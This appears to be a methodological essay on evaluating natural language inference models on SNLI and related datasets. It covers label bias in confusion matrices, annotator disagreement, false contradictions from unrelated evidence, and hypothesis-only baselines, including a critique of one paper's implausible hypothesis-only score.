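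The training method gives a further reason to expect a balance. The model's final layer adds a constant to the score for each label. The slope of the training loss with respect to neutral's constant is the model's average probability for neutral minus the share of training items that are neutral. Training therefore lowers the constant when the model gives neutral too much probability on average, and stops changing it when the average equals the share. This applies to probabilities on the training data, and the model's final answers on new items could still favor one label. But SNLI's development items closely resemble its training items, so a strong default would be surprising there. It is more likely on text that differs from the training data.

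None of this rules out word-level bias, since the effects of different words can cancel out in the matrix.

### What a real surplus looks like

The same calculations work for other published matrices. In the table below, the last three columns give the number of times the model used each label, divided by the number of items for which that label was correct.

| Model and test items | Missed contradictions called neutral | E | N | C |
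|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, SNLI (Phan) | 78% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| ELECTRA-small, SNLI with emoji (Aluguvelly) | 55% | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| ELECTRA-small, SNLI with an added clause (Bhullar) | 87% | 0.08 | 1.36 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, financial text (*FinNLI*) | 73% | 1.16 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

*FinNLI* (2025) is a dataset of financial text. On the part of its test set that the researchers generated with GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B clearly had a label-level bias towards entailment. It labelled 209 neutral items as entailment and only 60 entailment items as neutral, a difference of about nine standard errors. It predicted neutral 351 times, although 490 items were neutral. Even so, it labelled 55 of its 75 missed contradictions as neutral. A model can therefore label most of its missed contradictions as neutral even when it predicts neutral far too rarely, so the 78% for ELECTRA-small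 is not evidence that it defaults to neutral.

Bhullar added the words "and false is not true" to each SNLI development item, which shouldn't change any label. The model overused neutral, giving that answer 4,393 times when only 3,235 items were neutral, and it overused contradiction even more. Yet it made only 192 C→N errors, fewer than the model tested on the original sentences, so the C→N count alone doesn't reveal either surplus. The extra neutral answers came from entailments. The model labeled only 220 of the 3,329 entailments correctly.

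Aluguvelly's emoji test produced a smaller surplus of neutral answers, roughly 120, or about three standard errors. The model probably does lean toward neutral, but its surplus of entailment answers was larger, at about 180. The main change was that it answered "contradiction" too rarely.

A model can also answer "neutral" every time without clearly being wrong. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu, 2026) tested the linguistic principle that unusual wording suggests an unusual event. For example, "The chef caused the butter to melt" suggests a less direct method than "The chef melted the butter". The encoder DeBERTa-v3-large answered "neutral" on all 188 items of this kind and scored 0%.

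But the researchers derived the gold labels from the principle, so half were entailment, half were contradiction and none were neutral. Under the usual definition of NLI, "neutral" seems a good answer to whether a chef who melted butter did it in a normal, direct way, because the premise doesn't specify the method. Gemini Flash-Lite, a language model, also answered "neutral" to all 188 items when Butnaru and colleagues gave it an ordinary NLI prompt. When the prompt explained the principle, it matched all 188 gold labels. Because the test has no neutral items, it also can't be used to compare how often a model wrongly chooses neutral with how often it misses a correct neutral. The result is some evidence of whether models apply this principle unprompted, but it can't show that DeBERTa overuses neutral in general.

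### Explaining errors by reading them

Phan sorts the C→N errors into three patterns, with one example of each.

- Shared words: the premise describes two men working on computers in a workshop, and the hypothesis is "The men are unaware of what computers are." Phan suggests that the repeated word "computers" may have led the model to neutral.
- Related concepts: a laughing woman swings a pillow, and the hypothesis is "A woman makes her bed comfortable." Here the proposed cause is the association between pillows and beds.
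- Shared actions: five people are sitting on horses at a rodeo, and in the hypothesis bandits are sitting on horses before a robbery.

These plausible explanations would also fit many contradictions that the model got right. SNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis about a particular caption, so most contradictions have something in common with their premise. In one of the paper's examples, a boy slides down an inflatable ride in the premise and pierces one with a knife in the hypothesis. In another, two people stand near an ice cream stand in the premise and sell ice cream from a car in the hypothesis. Both pairs share words and a setting, and the model correctly labeled both as contradictions. (The paper includes them because a reweighted version of the model got them wrong.) If shared content leads the model to predict neutral, it is unclear why it didn't do so here.

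The patterns also overlap. "Sitting on horses" is both a shared action and three shared words, so two readers could easily put that item in different groups. Phan attributes all three patterns to the hypothesis alone, because a hypothesis-only classifier made similar errors. That can't be right as stated, because whether a word or an action is shared depends on the premise too.

Phan tested the idea about shared words by counting them. Premise and hypothesis shared an average of 3.00 words in correct answers and 2.96 in errors, which is practically the same. A third figure, 2.47, is for one type of error, but the paper is inconsistent about which. The column heading labels it E→N, while the text first applies it to all errors and later to C→N.

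If 2.47 is the figure for C→N, these errors had fewer shared words than correct answers, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. If it is the figure for E→N, it would make sense but has no bearing on missed contradictions. Entailments with few shared words are harder, so the ones a model mistakes for neutral should have fewer than average. Bhullar compared the 1,000 entailments whose hypotheses had the largest share of words in common with the premise to the 1,000 with the smallest share. A similar ELECTRA-small model got 95.1% of the first group right and 86.2% of the second.

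Even on the C→N reading, 3.00 is the wrong figure to compare with because it covers correct answers of all three labels. These include over 3,000 entailments, which tend to repeat more of the premise. Correctly labelled contradictions alone might average 2.3 shared words, in which case missed contradictions would have more overlap than correct ones. Longer hypotheses also have more chances to repeat a word, and a plain count gives "a" as much weight as "computers". The count therefore neither supports nor refutes the explanation.

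Phan concludes that it matters which words overlap and how their meanings relate, not how many overlap. That may be true, but the paper has no measurement that tests it.

### What a sound reading needs

Reading a model's errors is still worthwhile, because it can suggest causes that no one would think to count. To test those causes, the reader needs a random sample, a comparison group and a second reader.

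A few chosen examples can't show how common a pattern is. Phan later reports that 60% of the reweighted model's 227 new errors were contradictions mislabeled as neutral, but that figure comes from three of the five examples in the paper. Even if those five had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Small samples are common in this kind of work. *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025) sorted 20 errors from another ELECTRA-small model trained on SNLI and found that word overlap was the most frequent cause. With a sample of 20, a pattern found in half the errors could account for anywhere from about 27% to 73% of all errors. Phan's case has only 231 C→N errors, so one person could read them all in a day or two.

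The comparison group should be the contradictions that the model got right. If 80% of the missed contradictions share an action with the premise and 80% of the correct ones do too, there is no evidence that the shared action causes the errors. The size of both groups also matters. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of missed contradictions and 50% of correct ones. With 100 items in each group, the standard error of that 10-point gap is about 7 points, so the gap could well be chance. With 231 in each group, the standard error falls to about 4.6 points, and the gap is just large enough to take seriously.

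A second reader helps show whether the categories are clearly defined. The two should work separately, and the percentage of items they agree on isn't a sufficient measure because some agreement happens by chance. If each reader finds "related concepts" in 70% of items, they will agree on 58% of the items by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Agreement on 70% then covers only 12 of the 42 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement. This fraction, 0.29, is Cohen's kappa, and most researchers would consider it too low to rely on the category.

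Neither reader should know which items the model got wrong. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021), which is about systems that generate text, warns that researchers' goals and expectations can make them overlook some kinds of error. Someone who already believes that shared words cause C→N errors will notice shared words in those errors and may not look for them in other items. Settling the method beforehand also helps. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists questions to answer before an error analysis starts, including how many outputs to read, how to sample them, how many judges to use and how to check their reliability.

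### A procedure for checking one model

A single training run isn't enough to establish a small lean. Aluguvelly's ELECTRA-small was trained with the same learning rate and number of epochs as Phan's but with smaller batches, and it got about 61 fewer of the same items right. That difference is larger than the gap of 24 between the C→N and N→C error counts. Runs with similar totals can also give different answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example of two runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Both were 60% accurate, but only 20% of their predictions overlapped.

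The following steps should be enough to tell a real default to neutral from ordinary confusion:

1. Add up each row of the matrix, compare the totals with the known label counts, and recalculate the accuracy.
2. For each label, calculate recall, precision and the number of times the model used the label divided by the number of items with that gold label.
3. Subtract the errors out of neutral from the errors into it, and divide by the square root of their sum. A result between −2 and 2 could easily be chance.
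4. Do the same for C→N and N→C, and for E→N and N→E, in case a lean against one label hides a lean against the other.
5. Train the model at least six times with different seeds and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each run. If the surplus of neutral answers varied around zero from run to run, all six would fall on the same side only one time in 32. More runs don't make up for a small test set, so the check in step 3 still applies.
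6. Analyse altered sentences and text from other sources separately, because a model with balanced answers on SNLI may lean heavily towards one label elsewhere.
7. To look for causes, mix a random sample of C→N errors with an equal number of correctly labelled contradictions, hide the model's answers, and have two people mark the same features in every item.

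## Telling model errors from disputes about the label

A confusion matrix treats the gold label as correct, so a prediction that differs from it counts as an error even if the label is wrong or careful readers would disagree about it. C→N errors especially need checking. People also disagree about whether a pair is a contradiction or neutral, often because the two sentences don't make clear whether they describe the same event.

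### One sinking or two

The label for the premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" depends on whether both sentences describe the same event. If they do, the hypothesis is false and the label is contradiction. If they describe two sinkings, both can be true and the label is neutral. Bowman and colleagues used this pair to explain why labels in earlier NLI collections were often indeterminate, and they saw problems whether annotators assumed one event or allowed for two.

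Annotators who never assume that two sentences describe the same event will find hardly any contradictions. "A boat sank in the Pacific" would contradict only a sweeping statement such as "No boat has ever sunk in the Pacific." But always assuming a shared event gives absurd results. Annotators would have to say that a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts one about the speaker's lunchtime sandwich, because no single event is both.

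Later work supports the first worry. *PropSegmEnt* (2022) had annotators judge from context whether two texts concerned the same thing, and it attributes its corpus's small number of contradictions partly to the difficulty of making that judgment. The annotators of SICK, a 2014 collection, instead assumed that the two sentences were about the same thing or person. *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (2015) points out that many of SICK's contradictions hold only under that assumption. For example, "An ogre snores" doesn't contradict "An ogre does not snore" if the sentences describe different ogres.

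Bowman and colleagues tied both sentences in each SNLI pair to one photo, so that a false caption had to be false of the scene in the premise. Chen and colleagues call the assumption that both sentences describe the same scene "reference determinacy". It works well when the premise is about a dog lying in the grass, since a worker can safely assume that the photo has one prominent dog. But some labels depend heavily on it. All five annotators chose contradiction for the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road." The two sentences conflict only if they describe the same road at the same time.

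### How well SNLI's annotators agreed

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. Like Cohen's, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Researchers calculate it for a single label by recording only whether each annotator chose that label or another. The first row below covers all the SNLI pairs that Bowman and colleagues checked, and the other rows cover the development set.

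| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Items with this gold label | 3,329 | 3,235 | 3,278 |
| Items where only three of five annotators chose it | 486 (15%) | 677 (21%) | 351 (11%) |

If each label makes up a third of the annotations, two people will agree by chance 56% of the time on whether an item is neutral (1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3). A kappa of 0.60 means the actual agreement is 60% of the way from 56% to 100%, or about 82%. The same calculation gives 88% for entailment and 90% for contradiction.

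The three kappas also determine which labels people mix up. Two annotators differ over whether an item is neutral 17.8% of the time, over entailment 12.4% and over contradiction 10.2%. Each disagreement involves two labels and so appears in two of these figures. Solving for the three possible splits gives:

- entailment against neutral: 10.0% of the time
- neutral against contradiction: 7.8%
- entailment against contradiction: 2.4%

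These add up to 20.2%, which corresponds to the overall kappa of 0.70 that Bowman and colleagues report. Neutral is therefore hard to separate from contradiction and somewhat harder to separate from entailment. It has the lowest kappa because both of the common splits involve it.

### What a hundred votes per item add

Five labels per item are too few to tell a lopsided dispute among annotators from an even one. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MultiNLI items. They screened the workers with easy test questions and kept checking them throughout. They chose only development items on which three of the original five annotators had agreed, so ChaosNLI is a poor guide to how often people disagree on ordinary items.

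The new majority differed from the old gold label on 25% of these SNLI items, or 3.8% of the whole development set. For example, the inference that a woman wearing headphones on a bench is listening to music was originally labeled entailment, but 93 of the 100 new voters chose neutral. Contradictions fell from 351 to 280, and neutral items rose from 677 to 813. At least 71 items therefore stopped being contradictions, and most of them presumably became neutral, since entailment lost items too. A model that answered "neutral" to all 71 would match the new majority on most of them, but under the old labels all 71 would count as C→N errors, almost a third of a total like Phan's 231.

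The new majority isn't necessarily a better gold label for SNLI. ChaosNLI's instructions did not tell voters to assume a shared event, so some of them may have chosen neutral for pairs that count as contradictions under SNLI's one-photo rule. The majority label also varies a little from one group of 100 people to another. When Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 label 200 items from each corpus, its majority matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MultiNLI items.

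The models that Nie and colleagues tested, among them BERT and RoBERTa, made many of their errors on contested items. Their accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. RoBERTa-large matched the original gold label on 74.9% of the SNLI items in ChaosNLI, which implies about 380 errors. If it was right on about 93% of the full development set, close to its usual score on SNLI, then more than half of its errors were on these items, which make up 15% of the set. Measured against the new majority labels, its accuracy rose to 78.7%. On the MultiNLI items, however, it fell from 67.4% to 63.5%, because many items labelled neutral became entailments.

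Chen and colleagues used ChaosNLI to study which labels people confuse. They sampled 500 items from each corpus and calculated the correlation between the vote counts for each pair of labels. For SNLI, the correlation was −0.08 between contradiction and neutral, compared with −0.63 between entailment and neutral and −0.73 between entailment and contradiction. They interpret a strongly negative correlation as good separation, because items with many votes for one label have few for the other. With a correlation near zero, the number of contradiction votes barely predicts the number of neutral votes, which they take as a sign that people often split between the two.

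The −0.08 probably belongs to MultiNLI, because the overall rows for the two datasets seem to have been swapped. Chen and colleagues also report the correlations separately for items with and without ambiguous reference. Between entailment and contradiction, SNLI's correlations are −0.51 and −0.48 in these two groups but −0.73 over all items, while MultiNLI's are −0.70 and −0.74 in the groups but −0.50 overall. Swapping the overall rows would resolve both mismatches. SNLI's correlation between contradiction and neutral would then be −0.37, which is still the weakest of its three.

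Correlation is also a poor measure of agreement here, because the three vote counts for an item always add up to 100. If everyone agreed on every item and the labels were equally common, the correlation between any two labels' counts would be −0.5. If half the items had 60 votes for contradiction and 40 for neutral, and the other half had the reverse, the correlation between those two counts would be −1, even though people disagreed about every item.

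Counting the splits directly avoids this problem. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) took the 604 ChaosNLI items from MultiNLI on which no label had reached 60 votes, and recorded which labels had at least 20. These were entailment and neutral for 291 items, neutral and contradiction for 205, entailment and contradiction for only 32, and all three for the other 76. Neutral was therefore involved in the most splits and contradiction in the fewest, which is the same order of disagreement as in SNLI's kappas.

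Ambiguous reference plays some part in these splits. Chen and colleagues judged it unclear whether the two sentences referred to the same thing in about 47% of their SNLI sample. Majorities chose neutral more often on these items, and entailment or contradiction more often on the rest, as one would expect if some voters imagined two separate events. The SNLI correlations are −0.61 with ambiguity and −0.23 without, so by Chen and colleagues' own reading people separated contradiction from neutral better when the reference was ambiguous, even though the paper claims that ambiguity makes people confuse the two labels.

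### False contradictions from unrelated evidence

In fact-checking, a search system supplies the premise, and it may have nothing to do with the claim. A model trained only on pairs with a shared event has never needed to recognise this. To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called RefNLI:

1. They took claims from FEVER and VitaminC, two fact-verification datasets, and retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each.
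2. A RoBERTa model trained on several NLI datasets labelled every sentence in those passages against the claim.
3. They sampled sentences that the model had called entailment or contradiction and that did not come from the right Wikipedia page for the claim.
4. They labelled 1,143 of these pairs themselves. Three of them independently labelled a subset of 102 and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83.

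The result was 905 neutral pairs, 66 contradictions, 37 entailments and 135 ambiguous pairs. In one neutral pair, the claim is that Wales has a region rich in coal, and the evidence is about deposits of rare-earth elements. The RoBERTa model classified this pair as a contradiction. In one ambiguous pair, the claim is that Sabbir Khan directed his first film in 2001, and the evidence is that an unnamed "he" did so in 2009.

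Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned T5-large, another pre-trained language model, on different NLI datasets and tested it on RefNLI. They also tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model from 2023, on the same data, giving it eight worked examples.

| Training data or model | Neutral pairs found | Contradictions found | Contradiction verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 22% | 94% | 8% |
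| MultiNLI | 42% | 94% | 11% |
| Five datasets | 54% | 92% | 16% |
| Five datasets, filtered | 69% | 85% | 20% |
| Four datasets, without MultiNLI | 72% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 90% | 59% | 37% |

The percentages for SNLI correspond to about 738 contradiction verdicts, 205 neutral and 65 entailment. These total 1,008, so the scores appear to leave out the 135 ambiguous pairs. Only 62 of the 738 contradiction verdicts were right. Most of the errors are therefore false contradictions rather than a default to neutral, and pushing a model towards contradiction to fix C→N errors would probably produce more of them.

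A similar model had already misclassified every neutral pair in RefNLI, so the 22% doesn't estimate how the model would do on unrelated text in general. But the selection doesn't fully explain the tendency. Before selecting anything, Chen and colleagues found that the RoBERTa model labelled sentences from irrelevant pages as contradictions much more often than as entailments. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report that bart-large-mnli, a model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, gives unrelated text a contradiction probability of about 0.99, so their factuality score uses only entailment.

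A system that compares a claim with many passages, such as HallDetect, is particularly vulnerable to this. If one passage supported the claim at 0.95 and an unrelated one had a contradiction probability of 0.99, the claim's score would be 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04, and the system would flag the whole response.

The shared-event assumption is a likely cause, because it lets annotators label two loosely related scenes a contradiction. The comparison between datasets can't prove this because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the datasets differ in many other ways. To test the idea further, they filtered the five training datasets. They calculated the Jaccard similarity of each entailment and contradiction pair, which is the number of distinct words the two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. They dropped pairs that scored 0.15 or less, then resampled the neutral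 pairs to keep the labels balanced.

Ignoring punctuation, the sentences about the race car and the lonely road share one word, "a", out of 17 (0.06), so the filter removes the pair. It keeps the pair about two running dogs and pets on a couch, which shares two words out of 12 (0.17), although that contradiction also holds only if both sentences describe the same event. It removes the pair made up of the dogs sentence and "There are animals outdoors" (0.10), although that entailment doesn't depend on their describing the same event.

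Filtering reduced the false contradictions from about 326 to 220, but the model also missed five more true ones. Four in five of its contradiction predictions were still wrong. Leaving MultiNLI out of the training data did at least as well on all three measures. The filter also creates a new clue. It drops only entailments and contradictions, so every remaining training pair with very little overlap is neutral, and a model could learn to answer "neutral" whenever two sentences share few words. That would improve its results on RefNLI without teaching it to tell whether two sentences concern the same event.

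### Other reasons for a split vote

Jiang and de Marneffe sorted contested MultiNLI items into ten categories by the likely source of the disagreement. Doubt about whether the sentences referred to the same things was the only source for about 12% of items. The most common source, at about 29%, was an inference that is probable but not certain, such as taking a nod as agreement. The second most common was the meaning of particular words. In one example, the premise mentions squeezing about forty thousand people into what seems to be a stadium, and the hypothesis is that it doesn't hold many people. Three of five annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction.

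The 12% is far below the 46% of MultiNLI items in which Chen and colleagues found ambiguous reference. They counted any ambiguity they could find, whereas Jiang and de Marneffe looked for what might explain a disagreement. Most readers may also miss a given ambiguity. Anyone checking whether C→N errors involve a shared event therefore needs a written criterion, or the answer will depend on how hard each reader looks.

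Grammar offers no quick way to find the disputed items. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested whether negation, quantifiers such as "most" and similar features predict disagreement in ChaosNLI. These features accounted for only a few percent of the variation in disagreement between items.

Some disagreement is error, and people can often recognise their own errors. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items and write a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still stood by it. This removed 25% of the contradiction labels (212 fell to 159), 20% of the entailment labels and only 6% of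 the neutral ones.

In one case, the premise is that a price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that it can be as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction but later withdrew it, because a lowest price sets no upper limit. Two of the other three still accepted the reason given for contradiction. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that stable tendencies of individual annotators explained much of the disagreement in the same data. A single re-labeller would therefore apply one person's tendencies to every item.

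### Checking a sample of C→N errors

The following procedure separates disputed labels from likely model errors on SNLI:

1. Draw random samples of C→N errors, N→C errors and correctly answered items of both labels. Mix them, and hide the gold labels and the model's answers. The N→C errors are needed for a fair comparison. Removing 40 disputed items from Phan's 231 C→N errors, but none from the 207 N→C errors, would create an apparent lean towards contradiction.
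2. Ask at least four people to label each pair separately under SNLI's rule that both sentences describe one photo. Have them write a reason for each label and review all the reasons some weeks later. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators needed about 26 hours each for the first round of 500 items and 15 for the second.
3. For each pair that they call a contradiction, ask whether it would still be one if the sentences described different events. If not, put it in a separate group. A neutral answer is still an error under SNLI's rule, but it may be the right answer for a fact-checker whose evidence could concern something else.
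4. Compare the result with the existing votes. ChaosNLI has 100 for each item on which three of the original five annotators agreed. For the rest, at least four of the five chose the gold label, so a serious dispute is less likely. As a further check, look for contradictions that people consider quite probable. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, found that people gave SNLI's contradictions an average probability of about 2%, but they gave 50% to one about whether a celebrating wrestler was undefeated.
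5. Count a C→N item as a model error if the re-labellers still agree on contradiction and the earlier votes are not close to an even split. Report wrong labels and disputed items separately.

If 60 of 100 sampled C→N errors pass the last step, the estimated number of genuine errors among all 231 is about 139, with a 95% interval from roughly 122 to 155. The same check should cover every model in a comparison. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that 6.7% of 1,749 fact-verification items had wrong labels and another 9.1% were ambiguous, and that these items could significantly change model rankings.

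## Testing whether the hypothesis alone gives the answer

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that never sees the premise should do no better than guessing. On SNLI, such a hypothesis-only classifier does about twice as well as guessing. Its score measures the combined strength of all the clues in the hypotheses, including those that nobody has identified.

### The procedure and its first results

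Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the steps for any task whose items have several parts. Adapted to NLI, with a comparison added at the end, they are:

1. Delete the premise from every training item and every test item, and keep the labels.
2. Train a new classifier on the training hypotheses. It can start from a pre-trained encoder, but not from a model that has already learned NLI from full pairs.
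3. Measure its accuracy on the test hypotheses.
4. Compare that with the accuracy of always giving the commonest label.

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a classifier that represents a sentence by its words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where guessing gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% in the matched genres and 52.3% in the mismatched ones, where guessing gets about 35%. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

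In the same year, Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets with a neural network that reads the words of the hypothesis in order. In the table, the MultiNLI figures are for the matched development set, and the others are for test sets.

| Dataset | Where the pairs come from | Pairs | Hypothesis only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote hypotheses for a label | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
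| MultiNLI | People wrote hypotheses for a label | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| JOCI | People judged ready-made pairs | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | People judged ready-made pairs | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | People judged ready-made pairs | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | People judged ready-made pairs | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Add-one RTE | People judged ready-made pairs | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
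| SPR | Software converted data from another task | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Software converted data from another task | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Software converted data from another task | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote for the purpose show the largest proportional gains over guessing, which fits the idea that the writing task creates the clues. But Poliak and colleagues saw no clear overall trend by method of dataset construction, and the classifier gained about as much on SPR (21 points) as on MultiNLI (20 points).

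Dataset size may also affect whether the classifier beats guessing. It failed to do so on exactly four datasets, the four with 10,000 pairs or fewer. If size were irrelevant, the chance of this would be 1 in 210. Small datasets may contain clues that the classifier had too few examples to learn. For example, in *Examining Single Sentence Label Leakage in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) later used RoBERTa-large on SICK, one of the four, and got 60.0%, four points better than guessing.

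The clues also differ in kind. In FN+, which tests paraphrases, the clue was probably bad grammar. Software made many of the dataset's false hypotheses by substituting an unsuitable word, as in "That is the way the system creations." Poliak and colleagues read samples of 50 hypotheses and found that 88% of those the classifier had correctly called entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly called not entailed.

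SPR items concern the properties of people and things in an event, such as whether they were sentient. The classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", but it failed when the subject was a phrase like "Each side". Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are could judge the first two statements without a premise. A score above chance can therefore come partly from sound background knowledge, though such items test inference poorly.

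### A simple classifier or a strong one

The choice of classifier changes the score by several points. Proebsting and Poliak trained two classifiers on the same 133,629 SNLI hypotheses. Naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent, got 64%. BERT got 72%, answering about 520 more of the 6,525 evaluation items correctly. When Naive Bayes could use only the ten most informative words, it barely beat guessing, so even this simple classifier relies on many weak clues.

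A simple classifier is easy to inspect, because one can list the words that drive its answers, and it learns only from the NLI training data. A pre-trained encoder can also use word order, longer phrases and world knowledge from pre-training. For example, "A dog is driving a bus" is false of almost any photo, and an encoder may label it a contradiction for that reason, not because of a habit among SNLI's crowd workers. The encoder's score is therefore a better estimate of what a full model of the same type could get from hypotheses alone, but it measures annotation artifacts less cleanly.

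In other published results too, stronger models score higher than simple ones when given only the hypothesis. On SNLI, *Reading Why* (2026) reports 64.8% for a small bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. RoBERTa-base got 70% in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022), and RoBERTa got 71.4% and 71.8% with two different mixtures of training data in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). The gap is wider on MultiNLI, where fastText got 53.9% and T5-1.1-large got 61.7%. The T5 model was the best of those trained without premises in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023).

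It makes sense to use the full model's own encoder for the main hypothesis-only result and a bag-of-words classifier to check it.

### A score that is too high

Phan reports that ELECTRA-small scored 89.40% on SNLI's development set without premises and 89.69% with them, and concludes that the dataset has a severe hypothesis bias. No other published score without premises is close to 89.40%.

| Classifier | Without premises | With premises |
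|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (Proebsting and Poliak) | 64% | |
| Bag of words (*Reading Why*) | 64.8% | 65.7% |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | |
| Recurrent network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | |
| RoBERTa-base (Srikanth and Rudinger) | 70% | 91% |
| BERT (Feng and colleagues) | 70.1% | 88.3% |
| RoBERTa (Nie and colleagues, *Adversarial NLI*) | 71.4–71.8% | 92.6% |
| RoBERTa-large (Saxon and colleagues) | 71.6% | 90.6% |
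| BERT (Proebsting and Poliak) | 72% | |
| ELECTRA-small (Phan) | 89.4% | 89.7% |

The table leaves out Mathew, who used the same ELECTRA-small model and reports its score without premises as 57.7% in the paper's text but 45.80% in one of its tables. Both scores are far below Phan's.

Proebsting and Poliak got 86% to 96% with BERT on hypotheses written by language models. Phan, however, used SNLI's own hypotheses and ELECTRA-small, a much smaller encoder than RoBERTa-large. It is hard to see how ELECTRA-small could gain 17 points from clues that every other encoder missed.

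The most likely explanation is that premise text reached the classifier, which would make it a second full model rather than a hypothesis-only one. The error counts also support this. A classifier with 72% accuracy would make about 2,750 errors on the development set, but Phan's made 1,035, just 20 more than the full model. (That count implies an accuracy of 89.48% rather than 89.40%, a small slip.) None of the six types of error differs by more than 12, which could easily happen between two training runs of one model. For example, C→N errors went from 231 to 241, and E→N errors from 221 to 233.

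Confusing entailment with contradiction is the rarest error and may be the most informative. A classifier given only the hypothesis should often make this error, because "A man is outside" is true of one photo and false of another. Phan's classifier made it only 134 times in 6,607 items, compared with 132 times for the full model.

Phan's count of shared words gives a weaker hint, because it isn't certain which errors the column headed E→N covers. The average in that column was 2.56 for this classifier, close to the full model's 2.47. A classifier that doesn't see the premises should mistake entailments for neutral mainly when the hypothesis is long, so its average for those errors should be above the 3.00 for correct answers.

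This mistake is easy to make because programs for training NLI models normally join the two sentences automatically. If the instruction to drop the premise has no effect, perhaps because the program reuses inputs it prepared earlier, the program trains a full model and gives no warning. The premises would have to be present in both training and testing, because a model that had them in only one would probably do much worse. Other faults, such as development items in the training data, could also raise the score, but they wouldn't explain why the errors match the full model's so closely.

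The paper doesn't print any of the classifier's inputs, so it can't settle the matter. Anyone with the code could do so quickly:

1. Print several training and test inputs after the last processing step, converted back into text. Each should contain one sentence.
2. Shuffle the premises among the test items, leave the hypotheses in place and run the classifier again. Its probabilities for each hypothesis should stay the same apart from rounding. If they change, premise text is getting through.
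3. Train a bag-of-words classifier on the same hypothesis data. It should get about 64% to 67%. A much higher score would suggest that the text contains the label in some form.
4. Count how often the hypothesis-only and full models give the same answer. Saxon and colleagues' two models agreed on 70.0% of SNLI's items. Phan's error counts imply agreement on at least 79%.

The bag-of-words check can't replace the first two. In *Reading Why*, adding the premise raised the bag-of-words score by less than a point, so such a classifier would score about the same even if its input accidentally included premises. It does show whether the clues are unusually strong. If it gets 66% while the encoder gets 89%, the encoder is using information that other researchers' encoders didn't get from the hypotheses.

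### When a low score misleads

A score close to guessing means only that one classifier found no clue in one part of the input. Feng and colleagues show how little that can be worth with an artificial dataset made of code words. Each premise is one of three words (P1, P2 and P3 here) and each hypothesis is one of three others (H1, H2 and H3). The pair determines the label:

| | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
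| P1 | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| P2 | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| P3 | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every code word occurs once with each label, so a classifier given only the premise or only the hypothesis can't beat guessing. A model given both words can still score 100% by memorising the nine combinations, without any understanding.

Some clues in SNLI, such as the overlap in words between premise and hypothesis, can't be found from the hypothesis alone. To look for more, Feng and colleagues gave BERT the hypothesis plus the last noun in the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one item solved with the added noun, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." The answer was contradiction, and the most similar training items paired crying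 children with premises about children smiling at cameras.

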